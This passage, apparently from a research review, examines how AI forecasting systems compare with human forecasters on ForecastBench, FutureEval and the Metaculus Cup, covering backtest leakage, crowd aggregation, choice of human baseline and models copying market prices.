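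On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters had 0.1110. If the two were equally accurate, a gap of this size would appear by chance about 15% of the time, so Alur and colleagues describe them as statistically indistinguishable. Without its final adjustment, the system's best score was 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' score. But when Alur and colleagues also adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts, using the strength that helped them most, the AIA Forecaster still scored better.

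The researchers also had a language model flag search results that seemed to reveal later events, and they checked 502 of its decisions by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked such information. In a simpler version of the system, removing everything flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every heavily flagged question raised it to 0.1166. These changes are small compared with the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters.

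This check is reassuring about pages that state the outcome, but it would probably miss a search engine that ranked articles that turned out to be right above those that were wrong. Leakage also depends on the model doing the searching. When the researchers tried another OpenAI model, OSS-120b, 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the 1,610 prediction-market questions in a second test set. That version appeared to beat the market price, but the researchers dismissed the result as "a mirage".

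The training cutoff of o3 is also unclear, because Alur and colleagues give it as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. If May 2024 is correct, the gap between the cutoff and the first questions was under two months, which is shorter than Paleka and colleagues advise.

The researchers consider ForecastBench relatively easy. On the 1,610 market questions, the standard system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. They also ran the system in real time in August 2025, so that no answers could leak, and it scored 0.1002 against the market's 0.1111. Only 64 of the markets in that live test had closed, too few to tell whether the system or the market forecast better.

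### Sealed archives

In 2026 two groups tried to stop leaks by saving in advance the evidence that models would see. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. They repeated the searches every two days, stored the results with the time of collection, and gave them to language models once the outcomes were known. This preserves the ranking of the results as well as the pages. An earlier archive, Bench to the Future, stored pages but still used live Google search to rank them.

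The first ForecastGym batch opened on 14 September 2026 with 150 questions, of which 144 settled in time for scoring. After the questions settled, Tao and colleagues repeated the same searches with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results nearly stated the outcome. Bridgewater's estimate of 1.65% is a share of individual search results, not of questions. Each ForecastGym service returned roughly 50 results per question at each collection. If 1.65% of those results leaked the outcome at random, more than half the questions would still have at least one leaking result.

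All four language models were less accurate than the market when given the recorded evidence. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models, so a backtest score may depend as much on the search service as on the model. Recorded evidence also limits a model to the results of somebody else's queries, so it can't run follow-up searches of its own.

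FABench, described in Wang, Wang and Deng's *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), gives models more freedom. It poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Models can search about 20 million news pages that a web archive had captured before that date, and the search ranking uses nothing written later. They can also search the live web, but a language model first checks each page, without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

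Access to these sources improved all eight models tested. On the 54 questions that had a matching Polymarket price, the leading models did about as well as the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

Some leakage probably remains. The archive is sealed, but a present-day search engine still selects which live pages to offer. When the reviewer rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in only 14 that it had first let through. The two reviews mostly agreed, but both could have missed the same leaks. Wang and colleagues also disclose that someone who could already see the outcome wrote some of the questions.

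An archive cannot remove what a model learned in training. Most of the models in FABench came out after 1 July 2026, so some could have been trained on the answers. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely, because without search the best model had a Brier Index of only 55, against 50 for a constant forecast of 50%. But a model that had learned the answers to 19% of the questions and forecast 50% on the rest would also score 55, so a modest leak is still possible. ForecastGym prevents this by testing a model only on questions collected after its release, but testing each new model then has to wait for a new batch of questions.

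## How do AI systems score against people in live contests?

In a live contest, everybody forecasts before the event, so no archive or training set can contain the answer. Three such contests have run long enough to show how AI systems' performance has changed relative to people's. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In FutureEval, bots and paid professionals answer the same questions at the same time. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots on one leaderboard.

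### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute releases new questions every two weeks and updates the scores every night. Karger and colleagues began with 1,000 questions a round, half of which combined two questions, for example by asking for the chance that both events would happen. By October 2025 a round had 500 questions, split equally between dataset and market questions.

Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five sources: the conflict database ACLED, the economic databases DBnomics and FRED, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. One question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its average over the previous year. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least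 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025. Bastani and colleagues score the two types separately and average the results, so a good score on one type can offset a poor score on the other.

The Institute keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline board ranks models as their developers sell them, without search or other tools. On the tournament board, developers can add anything they like, including news search, extra training and combinations of several models. A new entrant appears after 50 days, because the researchers found they needed about that many days of forecasts to estimate accuracy reliably. A preliminary board scores entrants sooner, once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, but it leaves out market questions.

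In 2024, the superforecasters beat the best model by a margin that would appear by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the two were equally accurate. By October 2025, the best model on the tournament board was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the board in a year because models had overtaken it.

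Bastani and colleagues calculated that superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from a constant forecast of 50% to perfect foresight, compared with 60% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison depended entirely on older models that linked the two sets of questions. GPT-4.5's prompt also included market prices, which helped its score on market questions.

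The researchers extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters on market questions in March 2026, on dataset questions in June, and overall in November. The uncertainty range for the overall date ran from December 2025 to January 2028. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, a month earlier than projected. In July, four months after the projected date for market questions, a system by the company Cassi became the first to rank above the superforecasters on them.

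In July the Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that several systems had probably reached overall parity with superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These numbers do not prove equality, since a slightly worse system could easily produce them too. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

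AI systems do better on dataset questions. On the preliminary board in July, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters, and the company Torchcast had built the top three. These questions suit software because a forecaster can answer them largely by looking up a long data series and calculating how often it rises. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel events that no data series covers.

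Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this reading of Cassi's lead. It cites two market questions, one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and the other on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Much of the information needed to answer both is in sports databases and climate records. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Institute itself had given these questions as examples. They show that a market question need not be about a novel event, but they do not show how many market questions are like this, or that Cassi's lead came from them.

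### FutureEval

FutureEval makes a more direct comparison, because Metaculus puts the same questions to bots and Pro Forecasters in the same period. It draws the Pros' questions at random from those it is about to give the bots. The Pros have three days to answer and can read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answer in the last hour and a half of those three days and can't see the Pros' forecasts or discussion.

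The main result compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros. Metaculus ranks the bots by their total score on questions that the Pros did not answer, and the top ten become the bot team. Picking the team by results on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and on numeric questions it is an average of their distributions.

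The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
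| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, and the last interval in the table is calculated from that figure. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it allows for a larger true lead on either side. The change between the two seasons is far too small to count as progress (p = 0.784).

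The change since 2025 is much larger. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found very strong evidence that the Pros were better than the bots (p = 0.00001). By spring 2026, the bots gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the Pros did (geometric average), up from 82%.

It is less clear when the bots caught up. Their scores showed no upward trend over the first four seasons, and Metaculus notes that their true level could have been −15 throughout. The series has no score for autumn 2025, although Metaculus held a bot tournament then, so the improvement could have been sudden or spread over many months. The early scores are also not quite comparable with the later ones, because Metaculus simplified how it chose the bot team at the start of 2025.

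The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the teams nearly tied overall because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The head-to-head score produces this pattern when one side is more confident, as the Pros may have been.

People also did much better against bots in individual rankings than in the team comparison. On the 99 shared questions in spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots beat the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, Wilson found Pros in the top four places and six of the top ten. This is probably because combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. The Pros had read each other's forecasts, so each had some of the benefit of the group before Metaculus calculated a median. The bots had worked separately, so they had more to gain from being combined. In spring, the best bot alone scored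 −4.5 against the Pro team, while bot teams of two to ten scored around −2.

Results also differed by type of question:

| Question type | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The bots improved on all three question types and moved ahead on numeric questions, but the spring comparison had only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones. Numeric questions also give bots an advantage unrelated to foresight. The number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, for example, must be a whole number. A bot can raise its score by submitting a distribution with all its weight on whole numbers, while a person has to draw the distribution by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

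When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection accompanied a leaderboard of single models that all use a standard prompt, whereas the bot team combines ten of the best systems from outside developers. The spring result therefore does not show that the projection was too cautious.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup attracts hundreds of entrants each season and has about fifty questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). The summer 2026 questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Entrants can revise their forecasts while a question is open, and those who are closest to the answer for longest get the most points. This favours anyone who updates every day, which is tedious for a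 person but easy for a program. FutureEval avoids this advantage by scoring only the forecasts in place at closing time.

An AI system finished eighth in the Cup in 2025. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. When the summer Cup ended on 5 September, AI systems were first, second and fifth.

According to Hindustan Times, the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas who estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, a bot called laertes, which had been in the spring FutureEval team, was leading, with Cassi's system fourth and one by the British startup Mantic fifth. FutureSearch's system finished fifth, so the order near the top was still changing in those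 last two weeks.

The Cup is the only one of the three contests in which an AI system has finished first in a mixed field of people and bots, but it is also the weakest evidence of how AI compares with the best human forecasters. Anyone can enter, so the human entrants are not necessarily the world's strongest. They compete for shares of a $5,000 prize, so many have little reason to spend a week on one question. With about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably also been lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent AI successes in such tournaments "more like exhibition results", although its author works with Preseen and could have presented them more favourably.

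### Why some systems do better than others

Metaculus's in-house bots offer the cleanest comparison of underlying models because they share a prompt. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 65 of them against each other. GPT-5.1 came first with an average peer score of 11.3, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. The intervals around these scores overlap, so the order is uncertain, but newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5.1 and about the same as o3, which was already competing in early 2025.

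Letting a model reason for longer had a more consistent effect. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting scored better every time. With GPT-5.1, it raised the score from 4.6 to 11.3. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the higher setting would win all eight by luck once in 256 attempts. The real chance is higher than that, because all the bots answered the same questions and could have benefited from the same lucky outcomes.

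For a long time the software around the model, known as scaffolding, seemed to matter little. The best bot in the first quarter of 2025 used a single prompt, according to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. Metaculus's best simple bot placed second of 96 in the next quarter, but 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after the autumn tournament and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a leading model.

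Cassi's system uses a scaffold, software that breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then forecast from the remaining results, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system produces a final probability. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, if that model is already strong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a similar figure, placing general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

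The tournament rankings probably exaggerate the effect of scaffolds. Outside developers could switch to a newer model midway through the spring season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten most successful outside developers who answered its spring survey used GPT-5.4, while the best Metaculus bot ran GPT-5.1, so some of the gap between them must be due to the model. The simple bots' drop from 14th of 134 to 18th of 173 also looks smaller after allowing for the size of the field, since both ranks are just outside the top tenth.

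The survey doesn't show how much each factor matters. Using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score, at 0.42, but Metaculus tested 33 features, and none remained statistically significant after it corrected for the number tested. The same problem affects its finding that winners used about 1.7 sources of research on average, while other entrants used 1.0. More sources may improve forecasts, or developers who add a second source may also be more careful about everything else. Such care can affect results, as one developer lost about $500 in prize money because of an unnoticed bug that affected a rare type of question.

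Metaculus tested search more directly by giving eleven copies of a DeepSeek-R1 bot different research tools. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.5 and the news service AskNews scored 3.2, but the difference was well within the noise. AskNews clearly beat only three of the other set-ups. The bot without any research scored lower than the one with AskNews, but their intervals overlapped, so the test did not establish that AskNews was better than no research. The overlap is probably due more to the small number of questions than to news having little value, since the choice of search service mattered a great deal in ForecastGym.

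Most winning developers run their system several times and combine the answers, and many then adjust the result, for instance by limiting how high or low a probability can go. Adding more bots to a team stops helping quite early. In spring, scores fell steadily as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about fifty. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. The median of a large field is close to the forecast of an ordinary bot, and ordinary bots are still well behind the Pros.

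Metaculus found that the Pros beat the best bot in the last quarter of 2024 because they were better at discrimination, which means telling apart events that would happen from events that would not. It also found that the bot was as well calibrated as the Pros, or nearly as well, so adjusting the bot's probabilities would not have been enough to close the gap.

### How far one ranking carries over to another

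ForecastBench and FutureEval both show people losing most of a clear lead between 2025 and 2026, and neither shows AI systems significantly ahead overall. The models on ForecastBench improved steadily, while the bots on FutureEval made no visible progress for a year and then nearly caught up. This difference may be partly because ForecastBench uses a fixed set of superforecasters' answers from 2024, while the Pros on FutureEval answer new questions every season. If the Pros use AI for their research, better models help them too, so the bots have to improve faster than the Pros to gain on them.

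A system's rank also depends on the contest. Cassi's system led ForecastBench in July 2026 but had come sixth in the spring bot tournament. On the 99 tournament questions that the Pros also answered, it scored lower on average than any of the ten Pros. The gap to the lowest-scoring Pro was small enough to be due to chance, and Cassi was still improving its system during those months. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions, whereas more than a third of the 99 shared questions required a number or a choice from a list.

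Astral Codex Ten cites ForecastBench and the Cup for its claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. FutureEval's results support the claim that a team of ten systems from different developers equals the Pros. But a government department that buys a forecast from one company gets a single system's forecast, and in the summer of 2026 four of the ten Pros were still more accurate than any single bot in the tournament.

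## Which human forecasters should an AI be compared with?

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. The dates are more than a year apart only because the same models are being compared with different people. A claim that AI has "matched human forecasters" therefore means little unless readers know which humans were used, since they could be anyone from strangers answering an online survey to a paid team that debates each question for weeks.

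### From a survey to a professional team

The general public is usually the easiest group to beat. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific. Each had an hour to forecast 20 questions and explain the answers, or about three minutes per question, so a model that beats them does better than quick guesses by people with little practice. This is still harder than beating a typical member of the group, because the researchers scored the median of about 49 answers to each question, which was probably more accurate than most of the individual forecasters.

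Typical users of a forecasting site are more interested in the subject, but many of them do little work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's in-house bots, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group, and it finished below the group's middle. Points in the Cup add up across questions, so many of the other 1,076 people may have finished behind the bot simply because they answered few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives similar results for two seasons in 2025, when an in-house bot beat more than 90% of all participants but finished in the lower half of the regular forecasters.

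The Metaculus community prediction, which combines users' forecasts, is much harder to beat than most individual users. According to Metaculus, it has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A system could therefore beat nearly every user and still lose to the community prediction.

A system that beats one superforecaster or Pro could replace that person on similar questions, but these experts differ in accuracy. In the spring bot tournament, the ten Pros had average peer scores from 18.6 to 25.3. Beating the median forecast of a panel of such people is usually harder than beating one of them, and ForecastBench uses that median as its standard.

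A working team may be better still, because its members can question each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment says that even a basic commission from a client typically involves at least 16 superforecasters, regular updates, and red teams that look for flaws in the analysis. A system that beat such a team would probably forecast better than any human service an organisation could buy. No major contest compares AI systems with such a team. FutureEval's Pro team comes closest, since its members can discuss the questions, but they have only three days and can't revise their forecasts afterwards.

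### Why a crowd beats its average member

The advantage of a panel over its members is partly simple arithmetic. Suppose several people forecast an event, p̄ is the mean of their probabilities, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. Then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of a crowd's mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. This holds because each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's forecast and the mean. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel, since differences from a mean add up to zero.

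For example, three people give probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their mean is 0.767.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.070 | 0.016 |

The crowd's squared error is 0.070 − 0.016 = 0.054. This is lower than the members' average, but two of the three people did better than the crowd. Over several questions, the crowd tends to rise in the rankings because different people make the large mistakes on different questions. If the three people took turns giving the forecasts of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 over three such events, each would average 0.070 and the crowd would beat them all with 0.054.

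ForecastBench and Metaculus use medians for yes-or-no questions. Unlike a mean, a median can have a larger squared error than the group's members have on average. If two people say 10%, a third says 90% and the event happens, the median's squared error is 0.81, while the three individual errors average 0.54. In practice medians usually perform well, partly because one extreme forecast can't move them far.

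A crowd gains less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and r measures how closely their errors match, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The crowd's expected squared error is then

individual error × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average forecast of a crowd of ten has an expected squared error 55% as large as an individual's. If the correlation is 0.9, the figure is 91%, and adding more forecasters hardly helps. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event worsens the score of everyone who forecast sensibly. Errors are probably more correlated across repeated runs of one language model than across ten people, since the runs share training and often the same news.

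Comparing one model with a panel's median puts the model at a disadvantage, because the median combines many forecasts. A reader made this objection to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its updated leaderboard, which compared single models with the superforecasters' median. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The mismatch can also favour the AI. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster combines ten agents, and Cassi's system combines several models, so a win by either over one person would be partly due to aggregation.

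### How the verdict changes on FutureEval

FutureEval allows both comparisons on the same questions. The teams were nearly level in both spring and summer 2026, but nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in Wilson's summer results. A journalist covering either season could accurately report that AI had drawn level with expert forecasters or that it was still behind.

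The individual result also depends on how the organisers rank people. Metaculus used total scores, which penalise missed questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, placed 15th in spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions, but only four Pros had a higher average score than its 23.2. A ranking by average would have left at most four Pros ahead of every bot, the same number as in summer. The bot may have been lucky on the questions it answered, since its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 35. Still, the fall from nine Pros in spring to four in summer is weak evidence that individual bots improved much.

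In spring, a combination of the leading bots trailed the Pro team by about half as much as the best single bot did, although the difference between the combination and that bot is small enough to be partly noise. The individual Pros could see each other's forecasts, so they may have done better than they would have alone.

### Scores borrowed from other questions

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concluded that leading models had outperformed the human crowd but were still far behind experts. Both conclusions have been widely repeated in discussions of AI forecasting. Lu tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, using news articles from before each question's outcome. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of 334 questions, with a Brier score of 0.135.

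The human crowds compared with OpenAI's o3 answered different questions from the model. o3 scored better than the crowd in an earlier study of forecasting models (0.149) but worse than the crowd in the ForecastBench public survey (0.121). Lu acknowledges that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, so we can't tell from these scores whether o3 would have beaten either crowd on the same questions.

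The expert comparison has a different problem, which is that it sets a median against a mean. Ten forecasters paid by Metaculus had answered 157 of the questions in the main set, and Lu reports their score as 0.0225, about a sixth of o3's. But the results list that figure as their median score. Their mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's 0.135, which is also a mean over questions. A median is little affected by occasional large errors, and a forecaster scores 0.0225 by giving a 15% chance to something that doesn't happen.

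Comparing mean scores doesn't prove that o3 was better, because o3 answered all 334 questions and the experts answered fewer than half. On a smaller set from the end of 2024, the experts' mean was 0.122 on 41 questions, while the best model's was 0.131 on 130. The differences between experts and models on the two sets are in opposite directions, and both are small compared with the uncertainty. Lu's data therefore don't support the claim that experts were far ahead. Scoring the models on only the questions the experts answered would give a fairer comparison.

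### The 2024 superforecaster panel

Claims of parity on ForecastBench depend on 39 superforecasters who took part in a single nine-day exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues assigned each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. From about halfway through, participants could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and answer others beyond their original 20. Every question received at least three forecasts, and the average was eight.

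The original assignments account for only 780 responses, about four per question, so about half of the responses came from people who chose to answer extra questions, apparently during the group stage. They may have chosen topics they knew well, which would make the panel stronger than if every question had been randomly assigned. The panel's median had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model.

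Good Judgment argues that this design understates what superforecasters can do. The company would lose business if clients believed that a cheap AI system was as good, which gives it a motive to say so. But it also knows superforecasters' working methods better than most critics do, and readers can check many of its points against the published design.

In April 2026 the company objected that participants had too many questions and too little time. They had nine days to answer twenty questions, and each dataset question asked for up to eight probabilities, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. If half of a person's questions were of this type, they had to give about 90 probabilities. This schedule was much less rushed than the public survey's, but it left little time for the detailed research that a paying client might expect.

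The company also said that the participants "did not work in teams", which was too strong because the second half of the exercise allowed discussion. Good Judgment's July description, "working largely alone", was more accurate. A few days of optional discussion is still very different from being part of an established team whose members know each other's strengths and keep working on a question.

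Panel size could matter too. If the errors of any two superforecasters overlap by half (r = 0.5), the formula above implies that increasing a panel from eight people to 16 would reduce its squared error by about 6%. On market questions, where the panel's Brier score was 0.083, this would lower the score by nearly 0.005, about as much as Cassi's lead there in August 2026. If r were 0.8, the score would fall by only about 0.001. The real overlap could be inside or outside this range, so the smaller panel may or may not explain Cassi's lead.

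Another complaint is that the panel couldn't update its forecasts after the exercise. The AI systems also submit only one set of forecasts per round, so the rule treats both sides alike. It excludes updating, a skill that clients pay for, but allowing updates would not necessarily help the human forecasters, since a program can revise its forecasts frequently with less effort.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned about the age of the baseline when it announced a new superforecaster round. Good Judgment replied that another round with the same design would only "reset the clock" on the problem. It proposed a continuous public contest in which people and AI systems could update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

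Other superforecasters have also raised objections. In a survey the Institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that some who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little. One argued that, given enough entries, an AI would eventually pass the human score by chance. If each of 20 entrants had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. This objection applies more to a single system's first place than to the parity claim, because systems from several companies were close to the panel in July.

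Superforecasters are also more divided than Good Judgment's posts suggest. Another respondent whom the company quotes thought that passing the panel's median would be "a much higher bar" than being competitive. Alexander reports that a few top superforecasters told him they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

### Do teams forecast better than individuals?

Good Judgment bases its case for teamwork on randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that won IARPA's tournament. It says the trials showed that teams consistently outperformed individuals. Random assignment matters because the keenest forecasters might otherwise have chosen to join teams, making teamwork look more useful than it was.

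This is good evidence that teams help, but the company gives no figure for how much. Some of any team's advantage over an individual comes from combining forecasts, which ForecastBench already does by taking a median. The relevant comparison is therefore between a team whose members talk to each other and the median forecast of equally good people who don't. The effect of teamwork is also less certain for superforecasters than for ordinary volunteers, because the project put its superforecasters in teams instead of randomly assigning some of them to work alone.

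Discussion could reduce the benefit of combining forecasts if everyone adopts the most persuasive member's view. The forecasts would then differ less, so combining them would subtract less from the average error. Discussion still makes a team more accurate if it corrects more mistakes than it spreads, and the trials suggest it usually does.

Good Judgment illustrates its working method with its forecasts before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, an example it chose itself. Its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the Financial Times later tested was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates. A market forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.006, compared with zero for the superforecasters. Good Judgment also says that AI hasn't equalled its superforecasters in client work, but admits that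 the sample is small.

### Time, tools and prices

Giving people and AI systems equal conditions is difficult. FutureEval gives Pros three days and bots 90 minutes. *Telling the Future* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week. If this is right, the bots had time for far more work than the Pros did, despite their shorter time limit.

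AI and human forecasters can also be compared on cost. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A buyer might prefer a slightly less accurate AI system if it can answer hundreds of questions for the same money. But someone who wants to know whether AI has exceeded human ability should give people enough time and pay to do their best work.

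The timing of information can also favour one side. In the 2024 ForecastBench exercise, Karger and colleagues prepared the questions ten days before forecasts were due, and AI developers received them only in the last 24 hours. The researchers intended both sides to have the same information on the due date, but a superforecaster who answered early and didn't return to the question could have relied on week-old news.

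AI developers can prepare their bots in ways that aren't open to human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how startups use backtests to improve their bots' instructions. Superforecasters also have years of practice, but they can't forget an outcome and forecast the same question again. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the sources and format of ForecastBench's dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

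Market prices are another form of help. In the 2024 comparison, the best model without them scored 0.136 and the best with them scored 0.122. Dominus notes that ForecastBench takes these prices ten days before forecasts are due. Superforecasters could look up newer prices, so having the prices probably gave models less of an advantage over them than over members of the public, who had three minutes per question.

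### People who forecast with AI help

Human forecasters have also gained AI tools since 2024. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports, with people always involved. If today's Pros use AI too, a contest between them and the bots no longer measures unaided human ability. The old ForecastBench panel may be a better measure of that ability, since the AI models of July 2024 were much less useful for forecasting.

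Organisations usually need to know whether a person improves the AI system's forecast. A person can do so even if they are less accurate than the system. Suppose the system has a Brier score of 0.10, a person has 0.12, and their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts gives a score of 0.11 − 0.15², or 0.0875, which is better than either.

If the person's and the system's forecasts typically differ by only 10 points, their average scores 0.1075, and the organisation would do better to use the system alone. At these levels of accuracy, including the person's forecast helps only if the two typically differ by more than 20 points. People who read the AI forecast before making their own may move closer to it and so contribute less than they would by working separately, unless the AI also makes them more accurate.

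None of the three main contests tests this directly. An organiser could do so by giving forecasters AI help on a random selection of the questions and scoring the AI alone on all of them. Comparing the assisted forecasts with the AI's own would show whether human involvement was worthwhile, and comparing them with the unassisted forecasts would show how much the AI had helped.

| Baseline | Claim supported by beating it | Chief confound |
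|---|---|---|
| Median of a public survey | More accurate than the combined quick guesses of untrained people | Respondents have only minutes per question |
| Typical platform user | More accurate than a casual participant | Many users answer few questions |
| Community prediction | More accurate than nearly all individual users | The AI system may have seen the prediction |
| One superforecaster or Pro | Could replace that person on similar questions | The AI system may itself combine many forecasts |
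| Median of a superforecaster panel | More accurate than the combined forecasts of selected experts | The panel's size, effort and age |
| Team that discusses and updates | More accurate than a leading human forecasting service | Unequal time and cost |
| People with AI help | Human involvement does not improve accuracy | People may copy the AI forecast |

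## Does a good score show the model's own judgement or a copied market price?

For each market question on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, the model receives both the question and a probability from the site that published it. That probability is about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. A model can score well by repeating it, because the people who produced it have already weighed the evidence. A good score may therefore reflect the crowd's judgement more than the model's.

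GPT-4.5, which led the market questions in October 2025, came close to copying the market prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. They think copying explains how it stayed ahead of several newer models.

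The evidence is weaker for most other entries. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price, and that one leading anonymous entry was within half a point of the price on 67% of questions. But about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a similar forecast. An entrant could also have looked up a current price or reached the same number independently.

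Running the same model with and without the price gives a clearer answer. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its own baseline models, and Dominus compared the results across 30 runs. The median score on the Brier Index rose from 51.5 without the price to 68.1 with it, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. A constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Most of these models had no access to news, so 51.5 is roughly what a model scores when it knows little about current events. That score is much weaker evidence about a system like Cassi's, which researches each question.

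### The score for repeating the price

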